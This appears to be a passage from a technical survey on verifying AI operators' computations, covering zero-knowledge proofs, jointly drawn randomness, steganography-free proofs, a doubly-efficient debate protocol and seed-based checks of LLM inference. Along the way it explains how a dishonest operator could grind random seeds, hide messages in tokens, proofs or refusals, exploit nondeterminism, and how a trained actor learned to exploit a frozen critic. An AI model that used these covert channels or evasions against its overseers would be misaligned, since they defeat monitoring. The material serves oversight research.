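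According to Canetti and colleagues, these guarantees are like the one behind the lock icon in a web browser. They hold if certain well-studied problems are hard, the attacker lacks enormous computing power, and nobody makes an extremely lucky guess. The main obstacle for language models is the amount of computation required, since a large model performs billions of multiplications for each token. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore uses commitments without zero-knowledge proofs for now. The prover provides signed hashes of its records, and a secure facility checks a random sample by repeating the computation. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace this step if they became practical.

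### Making everyone follow the rules

The same approach works when several parties have secrets. In *How to Play Any Mental Game*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson consider players who want to compute something, such as a sum, from their secret inputs without revealing more than the result. They distinguish passive cheats, who follow the instructions but try to learn extra information, from malicious ones, who may do anything.

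For example, in one of their building blocks, Alice has two secret bits. Bob may read one of them, and Alice must not find out which.

1. Alice publishes a function f that anyone can compute but only she can invert.
2. Bob picks two random values, v and w. He sends f(v) in the position of the bit he wants and w itself in the other position.
3. Alice inverts f on both and uses a bit derived from each result to mask the secret bit in that position.
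4. Bob knows that inverting f(v) gives v, so he can unmask the bit he wanted. He can't invert f on w, so the other bit stays hidden.

This works if Bob is passive. But a malicious Bob can send f(v) and f(w), and then read both bits.

To prevent this, each player first commits to its inputs and random bits. With every message, it then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the message is the one the instructions require, given the committed values and the conversation so far. The claim being proved is an NP statement, and an honest player always has the witness. This turns any protocol that is safe against passive cheats into one that is safe against malicious ones. *Selected Topics in Cryptography* (Canetti and Lim, 2004) still follows the same two-stage plan of designing a protocol for players who obey the instructions and then converting it.

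Bob can still cheat by picking some value s, computing f(s), and committing to f(s) as his "random" value w. His message then follows the instructions and his proof is valid, but he can invert f on w and read both bits. The encrypted message in the cat picture relied on the same weakness. As *Parallel Coin-Tossing and Constant-Round* points out, when a computation is randomised, the protocol also has to force the player to use a truly random string, so it needs some form of joint coin flip.

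Goldreich and colleagues show that their method works with any number of passive cheats, but it tolerates malicious ones only if they are a minority of the players. A proof can expose a player who sends the wrong message, but it can't stop a player from dropping out. An operator could likewise refuse to provide a proof when the truth is embarrassing, so an overseer should treat a missing proof as a failed one.

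### A proof of authorship gives away the author

In imitation training, a full trace makes the critic's job too easy. The operator might be able to replace the trace with a zero-knowledge proof. It would commit to the actor's program and random bits before each round, then attach a proof to each of the actor's answers.

Giving the critic a zero-knowledge proof that the actor wrote an answer would hide every random bit but still ruin the training, for the same reason a trace would. The proof hides the witness but reveals that this statement is true. The operator can almost never give such a proof for a human's answer, so the critic can tell who wrote an answer by whether it comes with a proof.

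### A human wrote it, or the actor passed the check

The operator can avoid this by proving a weaker statement about every answer, whoever wrote it:

*A human wrote this answer, or the actor wrote it and its run passed the plagiarism check.*

Each half needs a witness. For the first half, the witness could be the human's signature on each question and its answer, made with a private key that the operator doesn't have. For the second, the witness consists of the actor's weights, its random bits and whatever is needed to open the commitments. With these, the proof can cover the whole run, including the result of the check. The operator always has a witness for one half unless the actor wrote the answer and failed the check. Because the proof is zero-knowledge, the critic can't tell which half is true.

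Suppose again that the actor copies in 20% of its answers and humans never do. The operator can't give a proof for the copies, so the critic recognises them, as it would if an adviser exposed every copy. The critic's accuracy is again 60%, and the actor has the same reason to stop copying.

The difference is that the actor's program doesn't have to be reversible, because nobody needs to find random bits that would have led the actor to write the human's answer. The actor can therefore hash its random bits with SHA-256 without losing any reward. The table gives the critic's accuracy under each scheme, assuming the adviser and the plagiarism check both catch every copy.

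| Actor | Proof that the actor wrote the answer | Adviser and misinformer | Either-or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never copies, reversible program | About 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Never copies, irreversible program | About 100% | About 100% | 50% |
| Copies 20% of the time, reversible program | About 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Copies 20% of the time, irreversible program | About 100% | About 100% | 60% |

For an actor that never copies, only the either-or proof gives the ideal accuracy of 50% with both kinds of program.

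Proofs for human answers and proofs for the actor's copies need the same format and timing, because the critic could learn to recognise the human ones if they were shorter or arrived sooner. The scheme also relies on the humans not to sign any of the actor's copies, since a signature would give the operator a valid witness for that copy.

The proof is useful when the actor and the critic belong to different organisations, or when an outside auditor wants to confirm that the operator applied the check. If the critic's owner trusts the operator, this cryptography is unnecessary, because the operator can run the check itself and reduce the actor's reward whenever the check fails.

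### Why someone has to fix the check in advance

The check must be a definite program that everyone agrees on before the round. Canetti and colleagues observe that many potential uses of zero-knowledge proofs run into trouble because it is unclear exactly what to prove. Auctions are an exception, since economists largely agree on what makes one fair to bidders. Plagiarism is harder to define. A check might search a particular library for any 50-word passage that also appears in the answer, but it would miss a novel that the actor had reworded. A better check could trace the run and test whether text from a stored book affected the answer, but then someone has to specify how much influence counts as copying.

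During training, an actor can also find gaps in a fixed check. When Chi and colleagues froze their critic, the actor learned to exploit it within about 300 steps, and the same would probably happen with a plagiarism check that never changes. The operator can replace the check between rounds, as long as everyone knows which version applies.

Letting the critic choose the check would be a mistake, because it could choose one that no run can pass, and then only human answers would come with proofs. Even a check unrelated to plagiarism, such as "the seventh random bit is 0", would fail half of the actor's answers and raise the critic's accuracy to 75% against a perfect imitator. Each failure would also reveal a random bit.

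Ordinary false alarms have a similar but smaller effect. If the check wrongly rejects 2% of original answers, the critic is right 51% of the time against an actor that never copies. The actor then has some incentive to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms, such as quoting a well-known line.

### Two kinds of forgery

The simulator is much like the misinformer in *generative adversarial models informed by arguments*. Both produce fake evidence meant to look just like real evidence, and if the fake is good enough, the real evidence reveals no secret.

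But the misinformer has a much harder task than the simulator. It has to find random bits that lead the actor's program to the human's answer, because the critic will run the program and check. The simulator never has to find the sealed bits. It can seal anything it likes in the commitments that will stay closed, and it can reset the verifier or decide on the verifier's request in advance, so it can fake a proof about any program, including one that puts its random bits through a one-way function. The four-agent scheme therefore limits which programs the actor can use without penalty, whereas a zero-knowledge proof lets the actor use any program and puts the burden on whoever designs the proof.

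The simulator also doesn't have to take part in training, because a proof that one exists is enough. The misinformer does have to be trained, and if it is bad at forging traces, the actor loses reward even when its program is reversible.

Taylor's adviser still has one advantage, because it can report a fault that nobody anticipated. An operator could use both methods by running an adviser during development and adding each new kind of fault it finds to the check.

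## Who should choose the random bits?

When an operator commits to its random bits and proves in zero knowledge that they lead to its answer, the overseer learns that the program could have given that answer. For a randomised program this may provide very little assurance, because an operator who picks the bits can pick among the possible outputs. Sun and He (2025) point out in *VDDP* that ordinary soundness is not enough when many outputs are valid.

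If the model gives token C a probability of 0.2 and selects it when the 8-bit random number u is between 205 and 255, an operator who wants C can seal 230, and its proof will pass. The operator can steer a whole answer this way, one token at a time. Making the operator commit to its random numbers before the question arrives helps only if it can't guess the question. Even then, it could seal zero for every u, so that the model always writes the first token on its list with a non-negligible probability.

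### Drawing again until the result suits

An operator can also draw its bits fairly, look at the result, and draw again if it doesn't like what it sees. Cryptographers call this grinding. If a result has probability p, the chance of getting it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A result with a probability of 1% turns up within 100 tries 63% of the time, and within 459 tries 99% of the time. The overseer sees only the draw that the operator kept, which is valid in itself.

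The statistician in the earlier example hides a count of 412 with 100 coin flips. If the statistician makes 100 sets of these flips and keeps the one with the most heads, it will typically have about 12 more heads than average, and the published count will be about 424. With a million sets, the surplus grows to about 24.

Grinding is much weaker than free choice. Trying k times multiplies the probability of any result by at most k, so a result with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is still very unlikely after a trillion tries. An operator that can choose the bits freely can get that result immediately. The overseer can therefore gain a lot by requiring all the random bits to come from one short seed, so that the operator can only try different seeds. But the overseer, not the operator, should choose the generator. The usual definition of a secure generator covers only random seeds, so a generator could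 meet it and still output all zeros for one seed that the operator knows.

Supplying some of the randomness may not stop grinding, as Sun, Imola and He (2026) show in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*. They study surveys in which each person's device adds noise to its own answer. Suppose the server sends every device a random number, and the device mixes it with a random number of its own, then replies once with a noisy report and a proof that it followed the rules. Because a dishonest device sees the server's number before it has to settle on its own, it can keep redrawing its number until it gets a favorable report. Sun and colleagues prove that it will almost always succeed, as long as favorable reports are not extremely rare.

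### A coin flip by two parties

Reversing the order solves the problem.

1. The operator picks a random string a and sends the overseer a commitment to it.
2. The overseer picks a random string b of the same length and sends it openly.
3. The program runs on r = a XOR b.

This is a joint coin flip. Biswas and Cormode trace it to Manuel Blum's work on flipping coins over the telephone.

The result is uniform if either party is honest. Suppose the overseer is honest, and let s be any string of n bits. Then r equals s exactly when b equals a XOR s. The operator committed to a before b existed, and can't change it afterwards because the commitment is binding. Since b is equally likely to be any string, r equals s with probability 2⁻ⁿ whatever a is. Suppose instead that only the operator is honest, so a is equally likely to be any string. The overseer has seen only the commitment to a, which is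 hiding, so its choice of b can't depend on a. Then r equals s exactly when a equals b XOR s, which again has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Independent choices help even when both parties' bits are biased. If each party's bit is 1 with probability 0.6, their XOR is 1 with probability 0.48, which is closer to 0.5 than either party's own bit. If the two collude, they can produce any bits they like.

The overseer knows b but not a, and the operator never opens the commitment, so to the overseer every value of r is equally likely until the answer comes out. The operator then gives the same zero-knowledge proof as before, except that the program runs on a XOR b instead of on the sealed string. The overseer chooses b at random so that the operator can't rig the bits, and the operator chooses a at random to keep them secret. If the operator always seals zeros, the bits are still fair, but an overseer who guesses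 this will know all of them.

Everything else that affects the answer has to be fixed before the overseer sends b. Once the operator receives b, it knows r, so if it could still adjust the weights slightly or reword the question, it could try variations until one produced the answer it wanted.

The joint coin flip stops the cat painter from putting an encrypted message in the lowest-order bits of its picture. If those bits have to equal a XOR b, the operator can't choose them, and a string it didn't choose will decrypt to a particular 40-bit message about once in a trillion pictures. The coin flip also stops the malicious Bob of the previous section from "randomly" picking a value that he knows how to invert.

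### Noise that the publisher can't rig

Researchers have developed this idea furthest in differential privacy. Biswas and Cormode built a protocol for publishing a count, such as the votes for a pizza topping, with the number of heads in n coin flips added as noise. The voters publish commitments to their votes, so the publisher can't secretly leave anyone out. The protocol then generates the noise as follows.

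1. The publisher picks n private coins, seals each one, and proves that each sealed value is 0 or 1.
2. The publisher and the verifier jointly flip n public coins.
3. Wherever the public coin is 1, the publisher turns its private coin over.
4. The publisher announces the count plus the number of heads, and the verifier checks this total against the sealed values.

For example, if the private coins are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the public ones are 1, 1, 0, 0, the coins that count are 0, 1, 0, 1, which gives two heads.

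The verifier can check the total without opening any coin because multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers. The publisher seals a number v by publishing the commitment gᵛhᵖ, where p is a random exponent. Dividing a commitment to 1 by a commitment to a coin v gives a commitment to 1 − v, the opposite value of the coin. The verifier uses this to adjust the sealed coins according to the public ones, multiplies them together with the sealed votes, and asks the publisher to open only the product. Without the proof in the first step, a publisher could seal 1,000 in place of a coin and shift the count by about that much.

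In a test with a million people and 262,144 coins, the proofs took 6.6 seconds to make and 6.7 seconds to check, and the public coin flips took 5.0 seconds. These times don't include sending messages over a network. The number of heads in that many flips has a standard deviation of 256, so the published count would typically be off by a couple of hundred in a million.

Stronger privacy needs more noise, and therefore more coins. Privacy researchers measure protection by a parameter ε, where smaller values mean stronger privacy, and halving ε in this protocol requires four times as many coins. Sun and He report that the protocol takes more than 30 minutes at ε = 0.001. Their own system uses noise from the discrete Laplace distribution instead, building it digit by digit in binary from a few dozen weighted coin flips. The server commits to a seed, the verifier then sends a second seed, and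 a generator expands the sum of the two into all the coins. Their system made proofs between 50 and about 4,000,000 times faster than Biswas and Cormode's method, though the largest ratios compare a measured time with an estimate because the older method would have taken too long to run.

Sun and He also consider several servers that each hold part of the data and add noise. Two dishonest servers could agree that one will add some number and the other will subtract it. Each server's noise would still have exactly the right distribution, so checking the servers one at a time would not reveal the collusion, but the two values would cancel and the combined result would lose the protection of both. To prevent this, the verifier sends each server its own independent seed. The resulting noise values are then independent, whatever seeds the servers have agreed on.

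The same approach can certify that someone trained a model privately. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) first proves that testing a training service from the outside can't establish this. A dishonest service could check the training data for a hidden valid digital signature, reveal the data if it finds one, and otherwise behave correctly. Only someone with the signing key can trigger this backdoor, so an outside tester would never find it.

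Their alternative is to verify the training itself. The trainer commits to its data, finds good model weights in phases, and proves after each phase that the sealed weights are close enough to the best ones. The trainer and the verifier then jointly generate sealed noise and add it to the sealed weights. Training a simple classifier on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits took less than 20 seconds without verification. Verification took about three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method.

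Generating fair random bits takes under 13 seconds of the three hours, at least for this kind of model. The model has 784 inputs and the training has 16 phases, so the two parties need 12,544 noise values, each of which took less than a millisecond. Nearly all the remaining time goes on proving that the arithmetic is right. The method relies on convexity, a mathematical property that deep neural networks lack.

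### When one side walks away

Once the overseer has sent b, the operator knows the random bits and the overseer doesn't. If the operator dislikes them, it can pretend that its computer has crashed. If the overseer agrees to start again each time, the operator can grind as before, and a 1% result is again 63% likely to come up within 100 attempts. Suppose instead that the two are flipping a single coin, and the overseer tosses its own coin if the operator quits. The operator gets the side it wants on the first flip half the time. When it doesn't, it can quit and get that side from the overseer's toss half the time, so it wins in three cases out of four.

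A cleverer protocol can't remove this weakness completely. As Biswas and Cormode recount, Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't flip a perfectly fair coin if either can leave early. Roughly, the result has to go from unknown to known over a limited number of messages, so at some point one party can predict it better than the other and can bias it by leaving then.

Without one-way functions, one of the parties could make a supposedly fair coin land on its preferred side about 71% of the time, even if nobody were allowed to leave. This is a later theorem, which Biswas and Cormode also use. Berman, Haitner and Tentes strengthened it to any constant bias, so one couldn't even build a coin that a cheat could force to its preferred side at most 99% of the time. No protocol for verifiable noise can therefore withstand both a publisher and a verifier with unlimited computing power.

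The overseer needs a rule for what happens when a party quits partway through. Biswas and Cormode have the honest parties ignore the output, which prevents a rigged number from being published but lets a publisher suppress a number it dislikes by quitting. An overseer with some power over the operator can do better by treating an interrupted run as a failure, just as it would treat a missing proof. The operator then gains by quitting only if the answer it is hiding would have been worse for it than a failure.

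A survey that depends on volunteers can't punish people for dropping out. An earlier system called Vεrity deals with this by hiding the noisy report from the device that computes it. The server sends its random number in encrypted form, and the device computes on the encrypted number. Only the server can read the result, so the device can't withhold reports based on their contents. But this takes about 24 minutes of computing on each side for a single yes-or-no answer.

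The protocol by Sun and colleagues allows a device to drop out but prevents it from choosing which report to send. The device first commits to its answer and its random number, then receives the server's number, and finally sends its report with a proof. Only one report can pass the check after these steps. Making a proof took 104 to 248 milliseconds, and checking one took 9 to 16. The messages came to about a kilobyte, and the whole exchange took less than half a second, with network delays estimated from a model. For a million devices, the server would need 2.5 to 4.3 hours of checking, compared with roughly 50 years with Vεrity.

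The harm dropouts can do depends on the survey. For two common ways of adding noise, Sun and colleagues prove that attackers who can only withhold reports can cause less error than attackers who can invent them, by a factor proportional to √k, where k is the number of possible answers. With about 4,000 possible answers, √k is about 64. The effects of invented reports add up because attackers can all send the same one, while attackers who can only withhold reports are limited to those the coin flips produced, and much of their effect cancels out. The gain disappears when there are only two possible answers, and a third way of adding noise has no such gain for any k. The proofs are therefore most worthwhile for questions with many possible answers.

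### Debating a computation that involves chance

Joint random numbers also appear in a proposal for overseeing AI systems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a long task that depends on human judgement at many points. Its example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which someone must decide whether each study's methods are clearly flawed. People disagree about this, so the paper treats each judgement as random. If three quarters of raters would call a study flawed, the answer is "flawed" with probability 3/4.

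Asking people at every step would be too expensive, so debater A carries out the task and debater B watches for mistakes. Each step that calls for a judgement goes like this.

1. A states the probability that a human would answer yes, say 0.75.
2. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1, which it is supposed to pick at random. Say these are 0.62 and 0.91.
3. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which gives 0.53.
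4. The answer is yes if the result is at most the stated probability. Here 0.53 is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed.
5. B may now stop the debate. The verifier then collects human judgements on this one question, and A wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to 0.75.

If B never stops the debate, A's final answer stands.

Like the XOR, the sum modulo 1 is uniform if one side's number is uniform and independent of the other's. The protocol ensures this independence without commitments, by getting the two numbers from copies of the debaters that can't communicate with each other.

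A could cheat if it alone chose the random numbers. Suppose ten studies contradict the conclusion A wants, and a quarter of raters would see a serious flaw in each one. A could state the correct probability, 0.25, for every study and still choose numbers that exclude all ten, and B would have no grounds to object. With fair random numbers, all ten would be excluded in only about one in a million reviews.

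Stopping is a poor way for B to escape an unfavorable random number. Unlike quitting a coin flip, it leads to a check of A's probability rather than a new draw, and B almost certainly loses if that probability was accurate.

The main theorem of the paper (Theorem 6.2) applies to tasks that don't depend too delicately on the raters. A task M is K-Lipschitz if replacing the raters O by any other raters O′ changes its result only moderately:

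|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any single question. If K is 2 and no probability shifts by more than 0.01, the chance of a final yes shifts by less than 0.02.

Suppose such a task takes T steps, each question to the raters has length l, and the task gives the right yes-or-no answer with probability above 2/3. Then there is a debate with these properties:

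- If the right answer is yes, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent.
- If the right answer is no, an honest B holds any opponent to a probability of at most 2/5.
- An honest debater needs on the order of K²T log T steps.
- The verifier needs on the order of K² + l log T steps and K² human judgements.

If each debate has a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

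For a fixed K, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task, but K can itself grow with the task. Suppose a plan is approved or rejected by the majority of 10,000 judgements, each equally likely to be yes or no. If the probability of a yes rises from 50% to 51% for every judgement, the chance of approval rises from 50% to about 98%, so K must be at least 48. Since the number of human judgements depends on K², the debate saves little or nothing in such a case. The constants are also large. Even when K is 1, the verifier in the written protocol has to measure a probability to within 1/600, which it does with about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

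All the messages in this debate are public, including the random bits. The protocol only makes the bits fair, and B could hardly check the next step without knowing how the last one came out. When the bits don't need to be secret, a trusted outside source of random bits works just as well, and the computer-checked version of the theorem uses one.

### Messages hidden in the proof itself

An operator that can choose its random bits can also use them to send secret messages. Suppose the operator and an accomplice share a secret function that turns any text into 8 bits. The operator draws answers until one gives the 8 bits it wants to send, which takes 256 tries on average. It then publishes that answer, which is otherwise ordinary. Choosing the random bits by a joint coin flip blocks this channel because it leaves the operator with only one answer.

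But the operator still has to prove that it used the joint bits, and zero-knowledge proofs need random numbers of their own, such as the exponent t that masks the secret in the previous section's proofs. The operator could redraw t until the first message of its proof gives the 8 bits it wants. A second proof that it chose t properly would also need random numbers, so adding proofs never solves the problem.

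*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker et al., 2022) describes a server that answers questions with a secret classifier and proves that each answer is correct. A virus on the server could leak the classifier bit by bit through the random choices in the proofs. Earlier work had shown that such hidden communication is possible whenever a system's messages contain some randomness, and that no observer can detect it.

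They get around this result by adding a preparation step, in which each party publishes one message before anyone knows what will be proved. These messages fix all the randomness the parties will use later. After that, no efficient strategy can produce a second version of the conversation that an observer would also accept, so a sender can't hide even one bit in its choice of messages. In the server's case, the preparation could happen during training, before any virus arrives.

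This seems to conflict with zero knowledge, because it is hard to see how a simulator without the secret could produce the only acceptable conversation. To resolve this, the verifier publishes a puzzle with a single answer during the preparation. The later exchange, in outline, runs as follows.

1. The prover seals a zero.
2. The verifier reveals the answer to its puzzle.
3. The prover proves that either the original statement is true or the value it sealed was the answer to the puzzle.

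A real prover has to seal its value before it receives the verifier's answer, so it can only prove the first alternative. The simulator can run the verifier once to get the answer, reset the verifier to the start, and seal that answer. It then proves the second alternative. The new conversation differs from the first, but the simulator could produce it only by using the answer from the first run.

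At least one of the two parties must be honest during the preparation. A dishonest party may still hide something in its one preparatory message, but it cannot hide anything after that. Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove that if both parties are dishonest from the start, the goal is impossible except for statements that an efficient verifier could decide alone, which need no proof. Preparing once for many proofs also requires fully homomorphic encryption, a demanding tool that allows calculations on encrypted data.

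An operator willing to be seen misbehaving can still signal by staying silent. If it refuses to answer one question out of 1,024, its choice of which one conveys 10 bits to anyone who knows the code. Counting the refusal as a failure penalizes the operator for sending those 10 bits but doesn't prevent it.

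## What can be checked by re-running a language model, with and without its seed?

Re-running a large language model and comparing the results takes much less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof. An overseer who has the model's weights and the seed can work out which token the model should have picked at every position. Without the seed, the overseer can only judge whether the text is the kind the model would write.

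### Choosing a token with Gumbel noise

Most modern software for running language models picks tokens by the Gumbel-max method. The model gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ, called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. The software draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token, turns it into noise gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), and picks the token with the highest total

ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

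T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the noise disappears, and the software always picks the token with the highest logit.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. We can then take their logits to be the logarithms of these probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Logit | Random number u | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
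| A | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −1.24 |

Token B has the highest total, so the model writes B. The highest total always belongs to the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability. This value behaves like the time until an alarm goes off, if the alarm goes off at an average rate of pᵢ per second, which is 0.3 for B. The chance that a given alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates sum to 1, so B wins exactly 30% of the time.

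An overseer with the seed can recompute all this noise and check the text without generating it again. It runs the model once on the prompt and finished answer together to get the logits at every position, then adds the noise and checks whether each published token has the highest total. Processing a finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The overseer uses the published text as context at each position, so one odd token doesn't affect the later comparisons.

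The overseer's program must draw random numbers at the same points as the program it is checking. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that some programs, such as Ollama, draw no random number if only one token is left after they filter out the unlikely ones. If the overseer's program draws one anyway, its later random numbers no longer match, and an honest run looks like a run with the wrong seed.

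### Variation that nobody chose

Two honest runs of a model can give different outputs even with the same weights, prompt and seed. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, includes a list of eight numbers that has 102 possible sums, depending on the order in which they are added.

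Re-running a language model with the same prompt and seed can give a different answer because the batch size changes. A server handles several users' requests together, and its graphics chip (GPU) splits up its sums differently depending on how many there are, so one user's answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. People often blame the unpredictable order in which the GPU's many parts finish their work, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this plays no part when a language model writes text, because the same calculation on the same data gives identical bits every time.

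To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

One such difference can change the rest of the answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

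The formula y = A(x, r) is therefore incomplete, because the answer also depends on the circumstances of the run. The operator knows these circumstances and the overseer usually doesn't, so a dishonest operator can blame them for tokens it changed on purpose. Suppose that 2% of tokens are so close to a tie that the overseer would accept either of two. An answer of 1,000 tokens then contains about 20 such tokens, and the operator can hide about 20 bits by choosing between the two options for each. That is far less than the 1,500 or so bits an operator could hide by choosing all the random numbers, but a million answers could still carry 2.5 megabytes.

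### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes of this kind.

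Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 24% to 36%. The mode also slows down everyone's requests, even if only one user needs it. With 11 requests running at once, turning it on for one of them cut the total from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

1. The server writes a fixed number of tokens, such as 64, in the ordinary fast way.
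2. It recomputes these tokens in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the recomputed tokens match, it releases them to the user.
4. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards everything after it and continues from there.

This system generated 911 tokens per second when one request out of 11 was deterministic. When every request had to be deterministic, it recomputed at most 11% of the tokens. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) also leave most GPU routines unchanged and instead control batch size and shape.

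A system's deterministic mode may not actually be deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if the same prompt and the same random state always give the same logits, down to the last bit, whatever else the server is doing. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang in four ways, for example by changing the batch size or by splitting a long prompt into pieces. Three of the four configurations passed every test on one small model, but all four failed in every category of test on another. Qin and colleagues built an engine that passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and supported it with computer-checked proofs. They also point out that a deterministic system can still be incorrect, because a server that always runs the wrong model in the same way meets their definition.

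The overseer may also own different chips from the operator. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents routines for a model's linear layers, which do much of its arithmetic. These routines gave identical bits on three GPU architectures. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) instead describes a method that leaves the operator's software unchanged. The operator only has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the batch size at each step. An overseer with this record can reproduce every rounding error.

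The overseer doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. The main exception is a few routines for compressed models, in which the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

If a re-run must match the original exactly, an operator can't exploit near-ties, because any difference counts as a failure. Rounding errors also become useful evidence, since secretly adding requests to a batch usually changes the rounding, and the overseer can notice. Routines whose rounding doesn't depend on batch size would remove that evidence.

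Repeatable arithmetic matters most for models that produce hidden reasoning before they answer. An overseer who has the seed but not the reasoning must regenerate the reasoning token by token, rather than process the finished text in one pass. A single rounding difference along the way could produce a different answer.

### Allowing for honest differences

When exact repetition isn't possible, the overseer has to decide which differences have innocent causes. Karvonen and colleagues score each published token by how far its total is below the highest total. In the table above, B had the highest total, 0.30, and A had −0.88, so the score is 0 if the operator published B and 1.18 if it published A. Rounding rarely shifts the totals by much, so a shortfall of 0.01 probably comes from rounding, while one of 1.18 is suspicious. The overseer caps each score, so that a few extreme values don't dominate,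 and averages the scores over many tokens.

The test used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer, in nine setups. Five setups were honest and differed only in the GPUs or the software. The other four each had one fault: 4-bit quantisation (storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16), a compressed memory of earlier tokens, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. The table shows how often the published token was the one the overseer would have picked.

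| What the operator ran | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest setups | 99% | 99% | 95–100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Karvonen and colleagues report that honest runs match on more than 98% of tokens. The match rate is also surprisingly high with the wrong seed, because a language model usually gives one token nearly all the probability, and almost any noise then leads to the same choice. The evidence about the seed therefore comes mostly from the minority of positions where the probability is spread over several tokens.

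A common measure of a test like this is its AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty setup scores worse than a batch from an honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For detecting 4-bit quantisation of the largest model, the AUC was 0.53 with one token, 0.98 with 100, and above 0.999 with 300. But an overseer who can tolerate only 1% false alarms needed closer to 1,000 tokens for similar reliability. 100 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed, even at that false-alarm rate.

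The results were weaker when honest operators could use different hardware. On the largest model, an overseer who had to accept several kinds of GPU could not reliably detect the change in temperature even with 10,000 tokens, but a few thousand were enough when the operator and overseer used the same setup. One honest setup, which ran the same model in different software, produced differences about as large as those from the compressed memory. Karvonen and colleagues left this setup out of their main results for the model, and argue that users have to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

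All of these checks require the overseer to have the seed, which reveals every random bit in the run. Karvonen and colleagues want services to let users supply the seed for each request. That would stop the operator from trying seeds until it got an answer it liked, but it would also leave none of the randomness secret.

### Scoring text without the seed

The simplest way to check a model without its seed is to query it at temperature zero, where sampling uses no random bits. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B this way. One came close to the original model, and another matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, although two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest service could pass this test by running the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

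At other temperatures, the overseer can measure how surprising the text is by its cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the true model gives each published token. In the experiments above, honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.51 and the 4-bit version averaged 0.56. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that detecting faults such as quantisation this way can take 5 to 10 times as many samples as with the seed. Their own score missed the change in temperature on mixed hardware, but cross-entropy worked better there because a higher temperature directly makes the text more surprising.

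An operator can also manipulate the average cross-entropy by lowering the temperature, which makes text less surprising. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the 4-bit model at a temperature of 0.89 instead of 1.0, its cross-entropy fell to 0.46, and a detector of unusually surprising text did little better than guessing. The score that uses the seed still detected the fault.

### Comparing two sets of answers

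Other tests compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They then compute

(average matches within the trusted set) + (average matches within the service's set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets).

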